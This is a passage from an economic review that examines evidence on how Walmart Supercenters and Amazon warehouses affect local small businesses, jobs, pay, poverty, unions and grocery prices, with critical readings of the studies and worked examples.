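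Even with perfect data on companies, a comparison of 48 states would probably miss losses of the size Jia found. In the simplest version of Dean and Sobel's test, each additional Walmart is associated with about two more retail shops of one to four workers, but the 95 percent range implied by their figures runs from about 13 fewer shops to 17 more. Jia's estimate, that a Walmart closes one discount store and leaves about two others unable to recover their costs, is well within that range. The estimate for shops with five to nine workers is more precise, but its range still includes a loss of about two shops per Walmart.

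States also differ in many ways besides how many Walmarts they have. For every 100,000 people in 2000, Arkansas had about 345 retail shops with fewer than ten workers and Nevada had 230, though both were among the five states with the most Walmarts per person. Differences that large make it hard to detect the loss of a few shops per Walmart.

The state totals are more useful as evidence against extreme claims. Dean and Sobel were responding partly to a campaign group's report that blamed Walmart for closing 1,581 stores in Iowa, which they calculated would be almost 30 percent of the state's small businesses. A lasting loss of that size in many states would probably have shown up in those totals.

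### Iowa, county by county

County data should reveal more than state data, but *Wal-Mart and Small Business* (Hicks 2009) also found no significant effect of Walmart on the number of small retailers, using data on Iowa's 99 counties from 1989 to 2003. Because Walmart chooses where to open, Hicks used two instruments, one based on distance from Arkansas and the other on total income in a county and its neighbors.

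Hicks's estimates are also imprecise. With the distance instrument, a Walmart appears to add 42 shops with 10 to 19 workers to its county, but the 95 percent range runs from a loss of about 170 to a gain of about 250. For the smallest shops, it runs from a loss of roughly 10 to a gain of roughly 18. These results do not show that the effect was close to zero, so the estimates don't fully support his recommendation that governments neither favor nor restrict Walmart on small-business grounds.

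With both instruments, the estimates were positive for counties with a Walmart and negative for neighboring counties. None was statistically significant at the usual level, but we would expect this pattern if shoppers traveled to a Walmart and also spent money at nearby shops. A statewide total would combine the gains and losses, so it might show no change.

Sales in Iowa's smallest towns fit this explanation. Iowa State University's *ISU economists study Iowa communities 15 years before and after Wal-Mart* reports that retail sales in towns with fewer than 2,500 people fell by 30 percent after Walmart arrived in the state. This is a before-and-after comparison, so Walmart may have caused only part of the fall. Still, it shows that a small town can lose much of its trade without a visible drop in the state's count of shops.

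Hicks lists several limits of his study. It cannot show trade moving from one part of a county to another, and its small shops may include branches of chains. It starts in 1989, several years after Walmart reached Iowa. It also counts shops each year without recording how many opened or closed, although Hicks reports that earlier work on Pennsylvania found no effect on openings or closings.

### What the self-employed earn

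After a Walmart opens, fewer people may run their own businesses, but those who do may earn more. *Explaining self-employment success and failure* (2009) examined more than 3,000 counties and found that self-employment earnings were higher where there was a Walmart. The study also compared Walmart's influence with that of Starbucks, and looked at coffee shops and bars as places where people make useful contacts. The results for coffee shops and bars were mixed. In counties with both a Walmart and bars, earnings were lower than the separate effects would predict.

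The study treats the Walmart result as support for creative destruction, in which more productive businesses replace weak ones. That may be correct, but average earnings can rise without anyone earning more. If five shopkeepers each earn $20,000 and five builders each earn $40,000, the average is $30,000. If two shopkeepers close, the average for the remaining eight is $32,500. The result could also arise because Walmart prefers to open in growing places, where the self-employed probably earn more anyway.

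Dean and Sobel also argued that the average income and revenue of sole proprietors rose as Walmart expanded. Mitchell replied that sole proprietors include people with full-time jobs who earn a little on the side, and that most retail businesses with employees are incorporated, so they do not appear in the figures. She found that average revenue at retail companies with fewer than ten workers rose by 13 percent between 1982 and 2002, after inflation. The number of such companies fell by a fifth, so their combined sales must have dropped by about a tenth. Total retail sales rose by 56 percent over the same period.

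### Closures within a stable total

An invented county with 100 small businesses shows how the findings can fit together. Over a few years after a Walmart opens, it might have these changes:

| Type of business | Before | Closed | Opened | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops selling what Walmart sells | 30 | 8 | 2 | 24 |
| Restaurants, salons, repair shops and others | 70 | 7 | 13 | 76 |
| All small businesses | 100 | 15 | 15 | 100 |

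A study of competing shops would find that their number fell by a fifth, while a study of all small businesses would find no change. Both findings would be correct. But if the county would have grown from 100 small businesses to 105 without Walmart, staying at 100 would mean it had five fewer than it otherwise would have.

Other businesses might grow because shoppers who save money at Walmart can spend it elsewhere, empty shops may be cheaper to rent, and a busy store brings in customers for nearby restaurants. Only the gain for restaurants has direct support in the Washington data, and it was mainly among small chains. Dean and Sobel offer the other two as explanations but did not measure them separately.

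Mitchell tested whether new small businesses replaced the shops that closed by counting restaurants, salons, dry cleaners and similar businesses along with shops. Between 1998 and 2004, the number of these companies with fewer than ten workers fell by more than 18,000, or 11 percent relative to population. This makes full replacement less likely, at least among businesses that need a shopfront, but it does not show how much of the decline Walmart caused.

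Ordinary turnover makes closures harder to see in total employment. In a typical year, independent shops around Washington added jobs equal to 22 percent of their workforce and cut jobs equal to 19.5 percent. Employment at these shops grew over the whole period, even as those closest to a new big-box store selling the same kinds of goods were closing.

Replacement also depends on how easily people can start a different kind of business. Someone with a lease and some equipment can turn a clothing shop into a restaurant. A lawyer whose practice fails can't open a medical practice, so replacement may be slower in licensed professions unless the same license allows other work.

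## Walmart Supercenters and local pay

A Supercenter may affect employees' pay as well as shop owners' incomes. If rival shops close or shrink, the workers they lay off need new jobs, and the Supercenter may be one of the few places hiring. Walmart could then pay workers less than their output is worth, an ability called monopsony power. Local producers that supplied the rival shops may also cut jobs, so people outside retail could lose income too.

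Wiltshire tested both possibilities. Retail is a sensible place to look for monopsony power. The economist Kevin Rinz estimated that jobs in the average local labor market are less concentrated among a few employers than in the mid-1970s, but that concentration in retail has grown sharply. Equitable Growth (2022), a research organization that helped fund Wiltshire's study, reported his estimates in a brief.

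### A worked example of monopsony power

Suppose that in an isolated town the number of people willing to work in shops, L, depends on the hourly wage, w:

w = 6 + 0.02L

At $8 an hour, 100 people will work, and hiring each additional worker requires raising the wage by two cents. Each worker adds $16 an hour to the employer's revenue.

If many employers compete, the wage rises to $16, because a rival could offer slightly more than any lower wage and still make a profit. Solving 16 = 6 + 0.02L gives 500 workers.

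A single employer, by contrast, has to raise the wage to attract one more worker, and it has to pay the higher wage to everyone it already employs. With 249 workers, it pays $10.98. The 250th worker costs $11.00 plus a two-cent raise for each of the other 249, or $15.98 in total, which is just under the $16 the worker adds. The 251st would cost $11.02 plus $5.00 in raises, or $16.02, so the employer stops at 250 workers and pays them $11.

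Calculus gives the same answer. The wage bill is 6L + 0.02L², so an extra worker costs 6 + 0.04L, which equals $16 when L is 250. The employer keeps $5 an hour per worker, or $1,250 an hour in total, but would keep nothing if it employed 500 workers at $16.

If the government sets a minimum wage of $13, 350 people are willing to work. The employer has to pay everyone at least $13, so hiring another person no longer means giving the others a raise. Each worker up to the 350th costs $13 and adds $16. The 351st would need $13.02, and raises for the other 350 would bring the cost of hiring that worker to $20.02. Employment therefore rises from 250 to 350, while the employer's surplus falls to $1,050 an hour.

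A minimum wage of $16 would bring employment to 500, but anything higher would make every worker unprofitable. If employers competed for workers, a $13 minimum would change nothing, because everyone would already earn $16. A rise in jobs after a minimum-wage increase may therefore be a sign of monopsony power.

Few employers are the only one in their market. But an employer can have some of a sole employer's power if workers find it hard to look for other jobs, if the other jobs suit them badly, or if employers agree not to compete for staff.

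### Counties that blocked a Supercenter

Wiltshire studied 582 counties that got their first Supercenter between 1995 and 2000. For each, he built a synthetic control from 39 counties where local opposition kept Supercenters out through at least 2005. He therefore did not have to rely on planned opening dates or distance from Arkansas, the two disputed instruments in earlier studies.

He found the blocked projects on the blog of Sprawl-Busters, a campaign against large chain stores, and confirmed them in local news reports and council minutes. In Bedford Township, Michigan, officials voted in 2003 against rezoning land for a store. In Potsdam, New York, residents fought a store proposed in 1998. They lost in court but delayed its opening until 2008.

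Before the opening, each mix of blocked counties resembled its Supercenter county in characteristics such as population, employment, pay and the retail share of jobs. Wiltshire then applied a "bias correction", using the blocked counties to estimate how these characteristics affect the outcome and adjusting for any remaining differences between each Supercenter county and its mix. He averaged the results across counties, giving more populous counties more weight.

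### Jobs and earnings after five years

Wiltshire measured how concentrated retail employment was by squaring each employer's percentage share of retail jobs and adding up the squares. This index is 10,000 when there is one employer and 1,000 when there are ten of equal size. Five years after a Supercenter opened, the index was 20.2 percent higher than in the comparison groups.

This was a large rise from a low base. In 1990 the index averaged 149 in these counties, which is what 67 retailers of equal size would produce. A 20.2 percent rise takes it to 179, the equivalent of about 56 retailers of equal size. Concentration rose much more than the average in some of these counties.

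Wiltshire argues that Walmart's share of new hiring matters more than its share of jobs. He calculated that Walmart replaced about 69 percent of its workers each year, so a store with 350 staff would have hired about 1,558 people by its fifth year. That equals 88 percent of the average county's retail workforce before the store opened. But this percentage compares five years of hiring with the workforce at one moment, and other shops also replace staff often, so it doesn't measure Walmart's share of the available jobs.

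Total employment was 3.1 percent lower after five years, and total earnings were 4.3 percent lower. Most of the job loss was in goods production, where employment fell by 5.6 percent, while retail employment was 1.9 percent higher. The number of unemployed people rose by 7.3 percent. The table shows the estimated percentage changes by type of work. The last column is the change in average earnings, calculated from the first two columns.

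| Type of work | Jobs | Total earnings | Average earnings, estimated | Average earnings, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −3.1 | −4.3 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| Retail | +1.9 | +4.4 | −1.4 | +2.4 |
| All except retail | −3.2 | −6.3 | −10.0 | −3.3 |
| Goods production | −5.6 | −8.8 | −2.8 | −3.4 |
| Services except retail | −0.3 | −2.3 | −13.3 | −2.1 |

The job loss is large for one store. The median Supercenter county had 18,217 jobs in 1990, and 3.1 percent of that is about 570. Since the total includes the Supercenter's own 350 workers, other employers must have lost about 920 jobs, or 2.6 for each Walmart worker. The studies of retail jobs alone put the figure between 0.7 and 1.4. (Some counties had more than one Supercenter by the fifth year, which would lower the ratio.)

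These numbers come from the latest version of Wiltshire's study, a December 2023 discussion paper. In a 2022 version, total employment fell by 2.9 percent and total earnings by 5.2 percent, according to Equitable Growth's *How a large employer’s low-road practices harm local labor markets*. Retail employment also returned to its starting level in Wiltshire's earlier version, instead of staying 1.9 percent higher. The estimated overall job loss changed little between versions, but the other results changed more.

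### Checking the estimates against each other

Total earnings are the number of jobs multiplied by average earnings, so the three estimates for each type of work should be roughly consistent. They are for goods production, but not for non-retail work as a whole. If non-retail jobs fell by 3.2 percent and total earnings by 6.3 percent, average earnings should have fallen by about 3 percent, but the direct estimate is a 10 percent fall.

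The 10 percent figure also conflicts with the estimated 3.2 percent fall in average pay for all workers. Roughly 86 percent of jobs were outside retail, so a 10 percent fall in average pay in those jobs would have lowered the overall average by much more.

Some mismatch is unavoidable because Wiltshire built a new comparison mix for each outcome, and the set of counties varied slightly. But the bias correction seems to cause much of it. In services other than retail, average earnings fell by 13.3 percent with the correction and 2.6 percent without it. The correction estimates the influence of 14 characteristics from no more than 39 counties, so its errors could be large. A fall of about 3 percent in non-retail pay is more believable than one of 10 percent.

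The evidence is also weaker for total earnings than for total employment. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were zero. Wiltshire calculated it in three ways. All three p-values are below 0.02 for total employment. For total earnings, two are below 0.0001, but the third is 0.27.

The third method repeats the analysis 1,000 times as if the blocked counties had gotten stores. It then compares the real result with these placebo results, adjusting for how closely each comparison matched before the opening. A value of 0.27 means that about a quarter of the placebo results were at least as large as the real one after this adjustment.

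One of the two very low values is weaker evidence than it seems. It comes from a test that counts the earlier years in which the gap between the Supercenter counties and their mixes was as large as in year five. There were none, but the test covered only five earlier years, and Wiltshire had chosen the mixes to make the gaps in those years small. The other low value depends on the assumption that estimates for blocked counties are as noisy as those for Supercenter counties.

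The safest conclusion is that total employment fell. Even without the bias correction, the estimated loss is 1.8 percent and statistically significant. The estimated fall in total earnings, also without the correction, is 1.6 percent and could easily be due to chance.

### Whether the blocked counties are a fair comparison

Every estimate depends on the same 39 counties. If a few of them did unusually well for reasons unrelated to Walmart, many Supercenter counties would look worse by comparison.

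Walmart wanted to enter both groups of counties, but at different times. All the Supercenter counties got their stores by 2000, while in 20 of the 39 blocked counties the first proposal came in 2001 or later. Walmart may have become interested in some of those counties because they had grown well in the late 1990s. If so, their growth would make the Supercenter counties seem to have lost jobs by comparison.

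The location of the blocked counties is another concern. They include San Francisco and several university towns, such as Ithaca, Charlottesville and Gainesville, but none are in Texas, Georgia, Tennessee or the Carolinas, although Supercenters spread early through the Southeast. Wiltshire's matching also did not include any measure of how much a county depended on factories.

That omission matters because American manufacturing jobs fell steeply from 2001, when Chinese imports surged. If a county's Supercenter opened after 1995, the fifth year after the opening was 2001 or later. If Supercenter counties had more factories vulnerable to imports than counties where a Supercenter was blocked, the estimated effect of Walmart would include some of those factories' job losses. Matching on goods-producing employment in the early 1990s helps only if earlier trends predicted what happened after 2001.

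Wiltshire also used a form of difference-in-differences designed for stores that open in different years, and estimated a 2.6 percent fall in total employment, close to his main result. This suggests that the loss doesn't depend on the synthetic control method. But both methods used the same blocked counties, so any problem with those counties would affect both estimates.

### Pay in shops

The argument that Walmart held down retail pay starts from a rise in retail employment of nearly 2 percent in the year a Supercenter opened. If employers compete for a limited number of workers, that extra demand should push up pay. Wiltshire found no increase in average retail pay and concluded that Walmart could set wages below the competitive level.

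The main estimates don't clearly support this. Retail jobs rose by 1.9 percent and total retail earnings by 4.4 percent, which implies that average pay rose by 2.4 percent, but the direct estimate is a fall of 1.4 percent. Without the bias correction, the three retail estimates are consistent with each other and show almost no change in average pay. Wiltshire may therefore be right, but the increase in jobs is then only 1.1 percent. In a competitive market, a small pay rise might be enough to attract that many workers, and it would be hard to detect.

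Average pay can also stay flat if Walmart adds lower-paid jobs while pay at other shops rises. In 2000, established full-time hourly workers at Walmart earned an average of $16,882 a year, compared with $25,174 for full-time retail workers generally. The gap is somewhat exaggerated because the Walmart figure leaves out salaried managers. If ten people on $17,000 join 100 on $25,000, the average falls by about 3 percent even though nobody has taken a pay cut. The data also record earnings per worker rather than per hour, so more part-time work would look like lower pay.

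### Distant suppliers

Wiltshire attributes the loss of goods-producing jobs to Walmart's buying practices. As customers moved to the Supercenter, rival shops ordered less from local producers. Walmart's own suppliers often concentrated production in a few large plants elsewhere in the country, and some later moved it abroad. Walmart also pressed the suppliers it kept, including local ones, to cut costs, which they could do by reducing staff or pay. The affected local producers likely included regional soft-drink bottlers, industrial bakeries and dairies.

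Large new employers often help the businesses around them, especially if they sell to customers elsewhere and hire both skilled and less-skilled workers. Wiltshire expects harmful effects to be more likely when the new firm:

- sells mainly to local customers
- competes with existing local firms
- employs a large share of the area's less-skilled workers
- can press local suppliers to cut costs
- replaces the local producers that supplied its rivals with its own distant suppliers.

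The pattern of losses fits this explanation, but Wiltshire had no data on what local producers sold to shops. "Goods production" in the official statistics also includes construction and mining, which sell little to retailers. He also did not separate jobs lost because orders went elsewhere from jobs lost because Walmart demanded lower prices.

He does report that job losses outside retail were larger where the Supercenter had increased retail concentration more. For each additional 100 points on the concentration index, non-retail employment fell by about 1 percent more. This is some evidence that concentration and job losses are linked, though the relationship is barely statistically significant and both changes are estimates.

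A new firm that moves orders to distant suppliers can destroy local jobs even if it has no power over wages. An AI platform could have the same effect, since it would compete with local firms and supply its services from a distance, even though it would not employ local workers.

### The minimum-wage test

The federal minimum wage rose from $4.25 to $4.75 an hour in October 1996 and to $5.15 in September 1997, a total increase of 21 percent. Wiltshire compared counties that already had a Supercenter (182 to 188 of them, depending on the outcome measured) with mixes of 25 blocked counties. All were in states where the federal minimum applied. Since the increase affected both groups, he attributed any difference to having a Supercenter.

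By 2001 total employment was 6.5 percent higher in the Supercenter counties than in the comparison mixes, and retail employment 11 percent higher. A higher minimum wage also creates jobs in the worked example, so the result points towards monopsony power, and the loss of local suppliers alone can't easily explain it.

But the retail gain comes almost entirely from the bias correction, which estimates the influence of 15 characteristics from only 25 counties. Without the correction, the gain is 1.2 percent and indistinguishable from zero. The gain in total employment depends less on the correction and is 3 percent without it. The alternative method gave gains of roughly 9 percent for all jobs and 11 percent for retail, but neither was significant at the usual 5 percent level.

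An 11 percent job gain also seems too large, since it equals more than half of a typical Supercenter's staff. Most established Walmart workers probably earned well above the minimum wage. Those working full time averaged $16,144 in 1999, or $7.76 an hour assuming a 40-hour week. The minimum wage increase would have mattered mainly for recent hires and for staff at other low-paying businesses.

In 2001 total earnings were 2.6 percent lower in the Supercenter counties, which is also puzzling because they had 6.5 percent more jobs and the minimum wage had gone up. Wiltshire thinks the lower earnings may be noise. That is plausible, but the employment gain came from the same method and the same few comparison counties, so it could be noise too. The test therefore offers only modest support for monopsony power.

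### Poverty and household income

County totals can't show whose income fell, or whether other household members made up the loss. In *Power and poverty*, Lehner, Parolin and colleagues (2026) used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American families since the late 1960s. They found that a Supercenter opening was associated with a rise in poverty of 2.2 percentage points, or 18 percent. The estimate fell to 1.6 points when they accounted for differences in household formation, which matter because two people who share a home need less income than two who live apart.

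*Monopsony power and poverty*, the 2024 working paper behind the article, followed 4,688 people who were aged 15 to 55 when their county got its first Supercenter, between 1993 and 2006. It compared them with 4,307 people in counties without one, matched on their circumstances four years before the opening. It counted a person as poor if their household's income, after taxes and benefits, was below the official poverty line.

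In this version, poverty rose by 2 percentage points on average, and by 3 points ten years after the opening. Households earned $4,230 a year, or 6 percent, less than they otherwise would have. For a single full-time worker, that is about $2 an hour. INET Oxford's summary of the published research gives a smaller loss of about 4 percent per household.

Poverty rose most among people who were already badly off. It rose by 5.3 points among people who had no job before the opening, 4.9 points among those with below-median household incomes, and 3 points among those under 35. Among people who already had jobs, the increase was small and not statistically significant. Poverty rose by 2.4 points among people who worked in retail after the opening, only slightly above the average, so the harm extended beyond shop workers.

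Higher benefits and lower income taxes offset about a quarter of households' lost earnings. The average household received $200 more a year in benefits and paid $920 less in income tax. The researchers estimated the cost to government at $2.4 million per Supercenter per year, or $3 billion across all the openings they studied, and described this as conservative. At $1,120 per household, $2.4 million would cover only about 2,100 households, far fewer than live in a typical Supercenter county.

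These results agree with Wiltshire's on earnings but not on jobs. In the working paper, the probability of working in retail rose by 1.3 percentage points, while overall employment rose slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. The published article links the rise in poverty to lower wages among people with jobs. Wiltshire counted jobs located in a county, whereas the survey followed people, who might commute or move elsewhere for work, and this could explain some of the disagreement about jobs. But if total employment fell by 3 percent, more of those people should have been out of work.

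Following individuals also doesn't remove every difference between counties. *Monopsony power and poverty* reports that, within states, Walmart chose counties that were more rural and had fewer educated residents. The researchers could match a factory worker in one county with a similar worker in another, but the first worker's county might still have faced a worse decline in manufacturing. Poverty had followed similar trends in the two groups during the ten years before the opening, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a later shock that affected them differently.

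The size of the earnings loss makes this concern more serious. A Supercenter employs about 2.5 percent of a county's workers, so low pay at the store alone can't lower average household earnings by 4 to 6 percent. Most of the loss would have to come from effects on other employers, which researchers find hardest to separate from wider economic changes.

### Unions

If employers have the power to lower pay, unions might be able to resist. In *Countervailing Powers*, Choper, Lehner and Parolin (2026) used the same household survey to study union membership before and after a Supercenter opened. Even among places Walmart had tried to enter, Supercenters were less likely to open in heavily unionized areas, so Wiltshire's blocked counties probably had more union members than the counties he compared them with.

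After a Supercenter opened, union membership fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points, because fewer retail workers were members. (INET Oxford describes the fall as "up to 3.5%", which would be much smaller. If 10 percent of workers were members, a fall of 3.5 points would leave 6.5 percent, while a fall of 3.5 percent would leave 9.65 percent.)

Union membership did not protect pay either, as the earnings of people who had belonged to a union before the opening declined faster than those of other workers. Choper and colleagues' results therefore suggest that unions were better at keeping a Supercenter out than at defending wages once it had opened. Union members' earnings may have declined faster because they were higher to begin with, which would fit Dube and colleagues' finding that Walmart lowered retail pay only in the better-paid metropolitan counties.

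## What shoppers saved, set against what workers lost

People who lost pay or work after a Walmart Supercenter opened could also buy cheaper food there, so whether they ended up better off depends on the size of both effects. Shoppers can save by switching to the Supercenter, or by staying at their usual store if it cuts prices to keep them.

### Walmart's own prices

Basker and Noel (2007), in *The Evolving Food Chain*, compared the prices of 24 grocery items in 175 cities each July from 2001 to 2004. In cities with a Supercenter, Walmart charged about 10 percent less than other grocers on average. The gap ranged from 2.4 percent for milk to 19.8 percent for frying chicken.

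In *Consumer Benefits from Increased Competition in Shopping Outlets*, Hausman and Leibtag (2005) found a price gap of 27 percent in food purchases that households scanned at home between 1998 and 2001. But they grouped supercenters with discount department stores and warehouse clubs such as Costco, which charge a membership fee and sell large packages cheaply. They also compared broad categories, such as coffee, so some of the gap may come from people buying different brands or sizes. For the same goods at Walmart alone, 10 percent is probably the better estimate.

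Later figures are similar. *Understanding Walmart's Impact on the US Economy and Communities* (Caminade and Lehmann, 2024) reports the prices of a basket of about 600 products in 2022 and early 2023. The average price was $9.65 at Walmart, $10.30 at Target and $11.15 at Kroger, so Walmart was 6 percent cheaper than Target and 13 percent cheaper than Kroger. Walmart paid for the review, which Caminade and Lehmann wrote for the consulting firm Analysis Group and which makes the case in Walmart's favor. They argue that Walmart's prices are often 10 to 25 percent below its competitors', that competitors respond by cutting prices or improving service, and that low-income families benefit most. The evidence that Walmart's prices are lower is good, but the evidence that competitors cut theirs is weaker than the review suggests.

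### Price cuts by rivals

In *Selling a Cheaper Mousetrap* (2005), Basker studied the prices of ten everyday items in 165 cities, using planned Walmart opening dates as she had in her study of jobs. Aspirin, detergent, tissues and toothpaste became 1.5 to 3 percent cheaper soon after a Walmart opened, while clothing prices did not clearly change. Across all ten items, prices fell by an average of 1.1 percent at first and 5.2 percent in the long run.

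Basker measured this fall in city average prices, which may include Walmart's own prices once it has opened, though Caminade and Lehmann present it as a fall in competitors' prices. If one of five surveyed stores is replaced by a Walmart charging 10 percent less, the average falls by 2 percent even if no other store changes its prices. Including Walmart could explain all of the initial fall, though probably not all of the long-run one.

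Basker and Noel removed Walmart's prices from the averages. When they compared different cities, each Supercenter was associated with prices 2.5 to 3 percent lower at other grocers. When they followed the same cities over time, prices fell only 1.1 percent. The first figure is probably larger because Walmart tends to open where prices are already low. As a check, they looked at prices for haircuts, movie tickets and other services Walmart doesn't sell, and found no effect.

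On these estimates, a shopper who switches to Walmart saves about $10 on a $100 basket, and one who stays with their current store saves about $1. The saving for those who stay depends on the store. Smaller grocers cut prices by 1.3 percent, while the three largest supermarket chains cut theirs by 0.5 percent, which was not statistically significant. Large chains often set one price for a whole region, so they may not respond to a single new competitor. They may also lose their most price-conscious customers to Walmart and keep the shoppers who mind high prices less.

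Hausman and Leibtag found a larger response. Between 1998 and 2001, the share of food spending that went to supercenters, discount department stores and warehouse clubs rose from 10.9 to 16.9 percent. Their estimates for 20 foods imply that this shift lowered supermarket prices by an average of about 3 percent. But much of that comes from the estimates for ham and lettuce, which are the two least precise, and without them the figure is about 2 percent.

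Using more detailed data, Arcidiacono, Ellickson and colleagues (2020) found in *The Competitive Effects of Entry* that supermarkets did not cut prices in response to a new Supercenter, even on individual products. Supermarkets within a mile of the Supercenter lost 16 percent of their revenue, and the loss shrank quickly with distance. Because the opening did not lead them to lower prices, the lost revenue came from lost sales. Supermarkets more exposed to Walmart did charge less than others, but Walmart's arrival had not caused the difference. The study used eleven years of weekly transactions and the exact date and location of each opening, so its result deserves more weight than comparisons between cities.

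Leung and Li (2024), in *Big-Box Store Expansion and Consumer Welfare*, found that after a supercenter opened in their zip code, households paid prices about 0.5 percent lower relative to the national average for the same products. They also moved about 6 percent of their spending to supercenters. If those stores were 10 percent cheaper, switching alone would lower the average price paid by 0.6 percent, so the whole saving could have gone to people who switched. Similarly, clients who stay with their lawyer would save nothing from a cheap AI service unless the lawyer's fees fell too.

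Shoppers who stay may still get better service. Caminade and Lehmann cite a 2011 study that found that stores facing more competition from Walmart ran out of goods less often. Some individual stores do cut prices, though their workers may bear part of the cost. After two Supercenters opened in Houston, a nearby Kroger lost 10 percent of its sales, lowered its prices and cut its workers' hours by 30 to 40 percent.

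### What the 3 percent measures

Wiltshire cites Hausman and Leibtag as finding that Supercenters' lower grocery prices were "worth 3% of average annual household income". Hausman and Leibtag's paper estimates the gain at 25 percent of what households spent on food, and says food made up about 12 percent of their total spending, so the gain was about 3 percent of total spending. The paper doesn't give the gain as a share of income.

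The paper's 3.0 percent figure is the amount by which the growth of these stores lowered average food prices between 1998 and 2001. With food at 12 percent of spending, that drop would save a household less than 0.4 percent of its budget.

The gain of 25 percent is an estimate of compensating variation, the extra money a household would need to be as well off if the stores disappeared. Hausman and Leibtag estimated how households chose between supermarkets and the newer stores as relative prices changed. They then calculated how far prices at the newer stores would have to rise before nobody shopped there, and how much money would compensate households for that increase. That amount was 20.2 percent of food spending. Lower prices at existing supermarkets added 4.8 percent.

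Most of the 20.2 percent is the value that the model assigns to having another kind of store to choose from, rather than cash savings. If 17 percent of food spending went to stores that were 27 percent cheaper, buying the same goods at supermarket prices would have cost households only about 6 percent more. The value assigned to choice is large because the households in the data responded little to price differences. Under the model's assumptions, this implies that many would pay much higher prices before giving up the newer stores, but they might instead have been slow to notice prices or change their habits.

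Shoppers plausibly gain more than cash, since buying food and clothes in one place saves time. In Leung and Li's model, based on 1,137 Texas households, a supercenter was worth about twice as much to shoppers as most other kinds of store, and a third of the gain came from saved trips. But the size of Hausman and Leibtag's estimate depends on their assumptions. When they let each household respond to prices differently, the total gain fell to about 21 percent of food spending. In other versions of that model, it ranged from 15 to 40 percent.

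The gain also looks smaller in dollars. The households in the data spent an average of $151 a month on food, so a 25 percent gain is worth about $450 a year. That is about 1 percent of income for a household earning $42,000, roughly the median at the time. Food at $151 a month would be 12 percent of spending only for a household that spent about $15,000 a year. The scanners recorded only food for home use, but the 12 percent may also include restaurant meals. If it does, 3 percent is too high even as a share of spending.

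On the other hand, the estimate counts only savings on food. It also covers all the newer kinds of store, so Walmart accounts for only part of it.

### Low-income households

Cheaper groceries save low-income households a larger share of their income because food takes up more of their budget. Caminade and Lehmann report that the poorest fifth of American households spend over 25 percent of their income on groceries, compared with 3.5 percent for the richest fifth. A 10 percent saving on all groceries would be worth over 2.5 percent of income to the poorest fifth and 0.35 percent to the richest.

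Poorer people are also more likely to shop at Walmart. In a 2005 Pew survey cited by Basker, 53 percent of people earning under $20,000 said they shopped there regularly, compared with 33 percent of those earning over $50,000. Hausman and Leibtag estimated that households with incomes below $10,000 gained the equivalent of about 29 percent of their food spending, compared with an average of 25 percent.

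Cheaper food may also mean that more people have enough to eat. In *Do Walmart Supercenters Improve Food Security?*, Courtemanche, Carden and colleagues (2018) used a Census Bureau survey of about 396,000 households from 2001 to 2012. Households answered up to 18 questions about whether they had enough food, and were counted as food insecure if at least three answers indicated a problem. By this measure, 14 percent were food insecure.

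In a simple comparison, households closer to a Supercenter were no better off, and on some measures slightly worse off. This could be because Walmart opens stores near people who already struggle to buy food. To correct for that, Courtemanche and colleagues used distance from Walmart's headquarters combined with time, the same kind of instrument that caused the dispute over retail jobs. They found that doubling the distance to the nearest Supercenter raised food insecurity by 1.2 percentage points overall and by 2 points among households with incomes under $30,000. (The model uses the logarithm of distance, so these figures strictly apply to a 2.7-fold increase. Doubling the distance would have about 70 percent of the effect.)

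They found no clear effect on the most severe category, in which people eat less or skip meals for lack of money. The main result held in most of their checks, including one that replaced distance from headquarters with distance from Walmart's food warehouses. It also held when they stopped adjusting for household income, which is important because that adjustment could hide any harm Walmart does by lowering earnings.

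This and the finding that Supercenters increased poverty could both be true, because the official poverty line is the same across most of the country and doesn't fall when local groceries become cheaper. A family that loses $500 in earnings but saves $600 on food may fall below the line and still be able to buy more than before.

### One household as shopper and worker

The 3 percent gain and Wiltshire's estimate that total earnings fell by 4.3 percent are percentages of different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that the average household lost 1.3 percent. The gain is a share of household spending, while the fall is a share of everything earned from jobs in a county, which excludes pensions and benefits and includes the pay of commuters who live elsewhere.

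The two estimates also describe different events. Hausman and Leibtag valued the presence of all supercenters, discount department stores and warehouse clubs, mostly in large metropolitan areas, while Wiltshire estimated what happened five years after a county's first Supercenter opened. Much of the 3 percent gain to shoppers is convenience rather than money, and the earnings are before tax. Neither estimate is precise, and the fall in earnings is only 1.6 percent without Wiltshire's bias correction.

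An example in dollars avoids some of these problems. Suppose two households each earn $40,000 a year and spend $4,000 of it on groceries. Both shop in the county, but one lives on a pension and the other works there. Each moves half of its grocery shopping to Walmart and saves 10 percent on it, or $200. If other stores cut their prices by 1 percent, each household saves another $20 on the rest. Under Hausman and Leibtag's broader measure, the gain is 25 percent of food spending, or $1,000 per household instead of $220.

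| Household | Cash savings only | Including the value of choice and convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Only shops locally | +$220 | +$1,000 |
| Also works locally, earnings fall 1.6 percent | −$420 | +$360 |
| Also works locally, earnings fall 4.3 percent | −$1,500 | −$720 |

The household on a pension gains in every case. The working household loses in three cases out of four, and a 0.55 percent fall in its earnings would be enough to cancel out its cash savings. Hausman and Leibtag didn't estimate losses to workers, but they thought it "extremely unlikely" that supercenters failed to bring consumers a significant overall benefit. That may be right for people as consumers, but many of them also work nearby and could lose earnings.

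The table also assumes that every worker loses the same percentage, when in practice some lose a job and others lose nothing. Take 100 working households like the one in the table, whose combined earnings fall by 1.6 percent, or $64,000. If each household gains $1,000 as a shopper, the average household is $360 better off. But if four households bear the whole loss, at $16,000 each, those four are each $15,000 worse off and the other 96 are each $1,000 better off. The 96 could fully compensate the four and still come out ahead, but taxes and benefits transfer only part of the money needed.

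## Amazon's warehouses, nearby shops and marketplace sellers

Amazon takes sales from local shops without opening its own, because it ships online orders from warehouses that may be in another county. Research on Amazon adds to the Walmart evidence by showing that jobs lost at shops can reappear in other places and occupations, and that a platform can compete with the firms that depend on it. In both respects, Amazon resembles an AI platform more closely than Walmart does.

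### Shop workers near a new warehouse

Online sales rose from 0.6 percent of American retail sales in 1999 to 13.3 percent in 2021. *Creative Destruction?* (Chava, Oettl and colleagues, 2023) studies how this growth affected shop workers by looking at the opening of fulfillment centers, the warehouses that pack and ship online orders. The paper calls their owner only "a major e-commerce retailer", but it mentions the company's Prime service, which identifies it as Amazon. Amazon had three of these warehouses at the start of 2000 and more than 90 by the end of 2016.

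The researchers had payroll records from 2010 to 2016 for 2.6 million people at 57 retail companies, about 18 percent of the country's retail workers. They used difference-in-differences, comparing counties that already had a warehouse with counties that would get one later. Counties that never got one were too different to make a good comparison.

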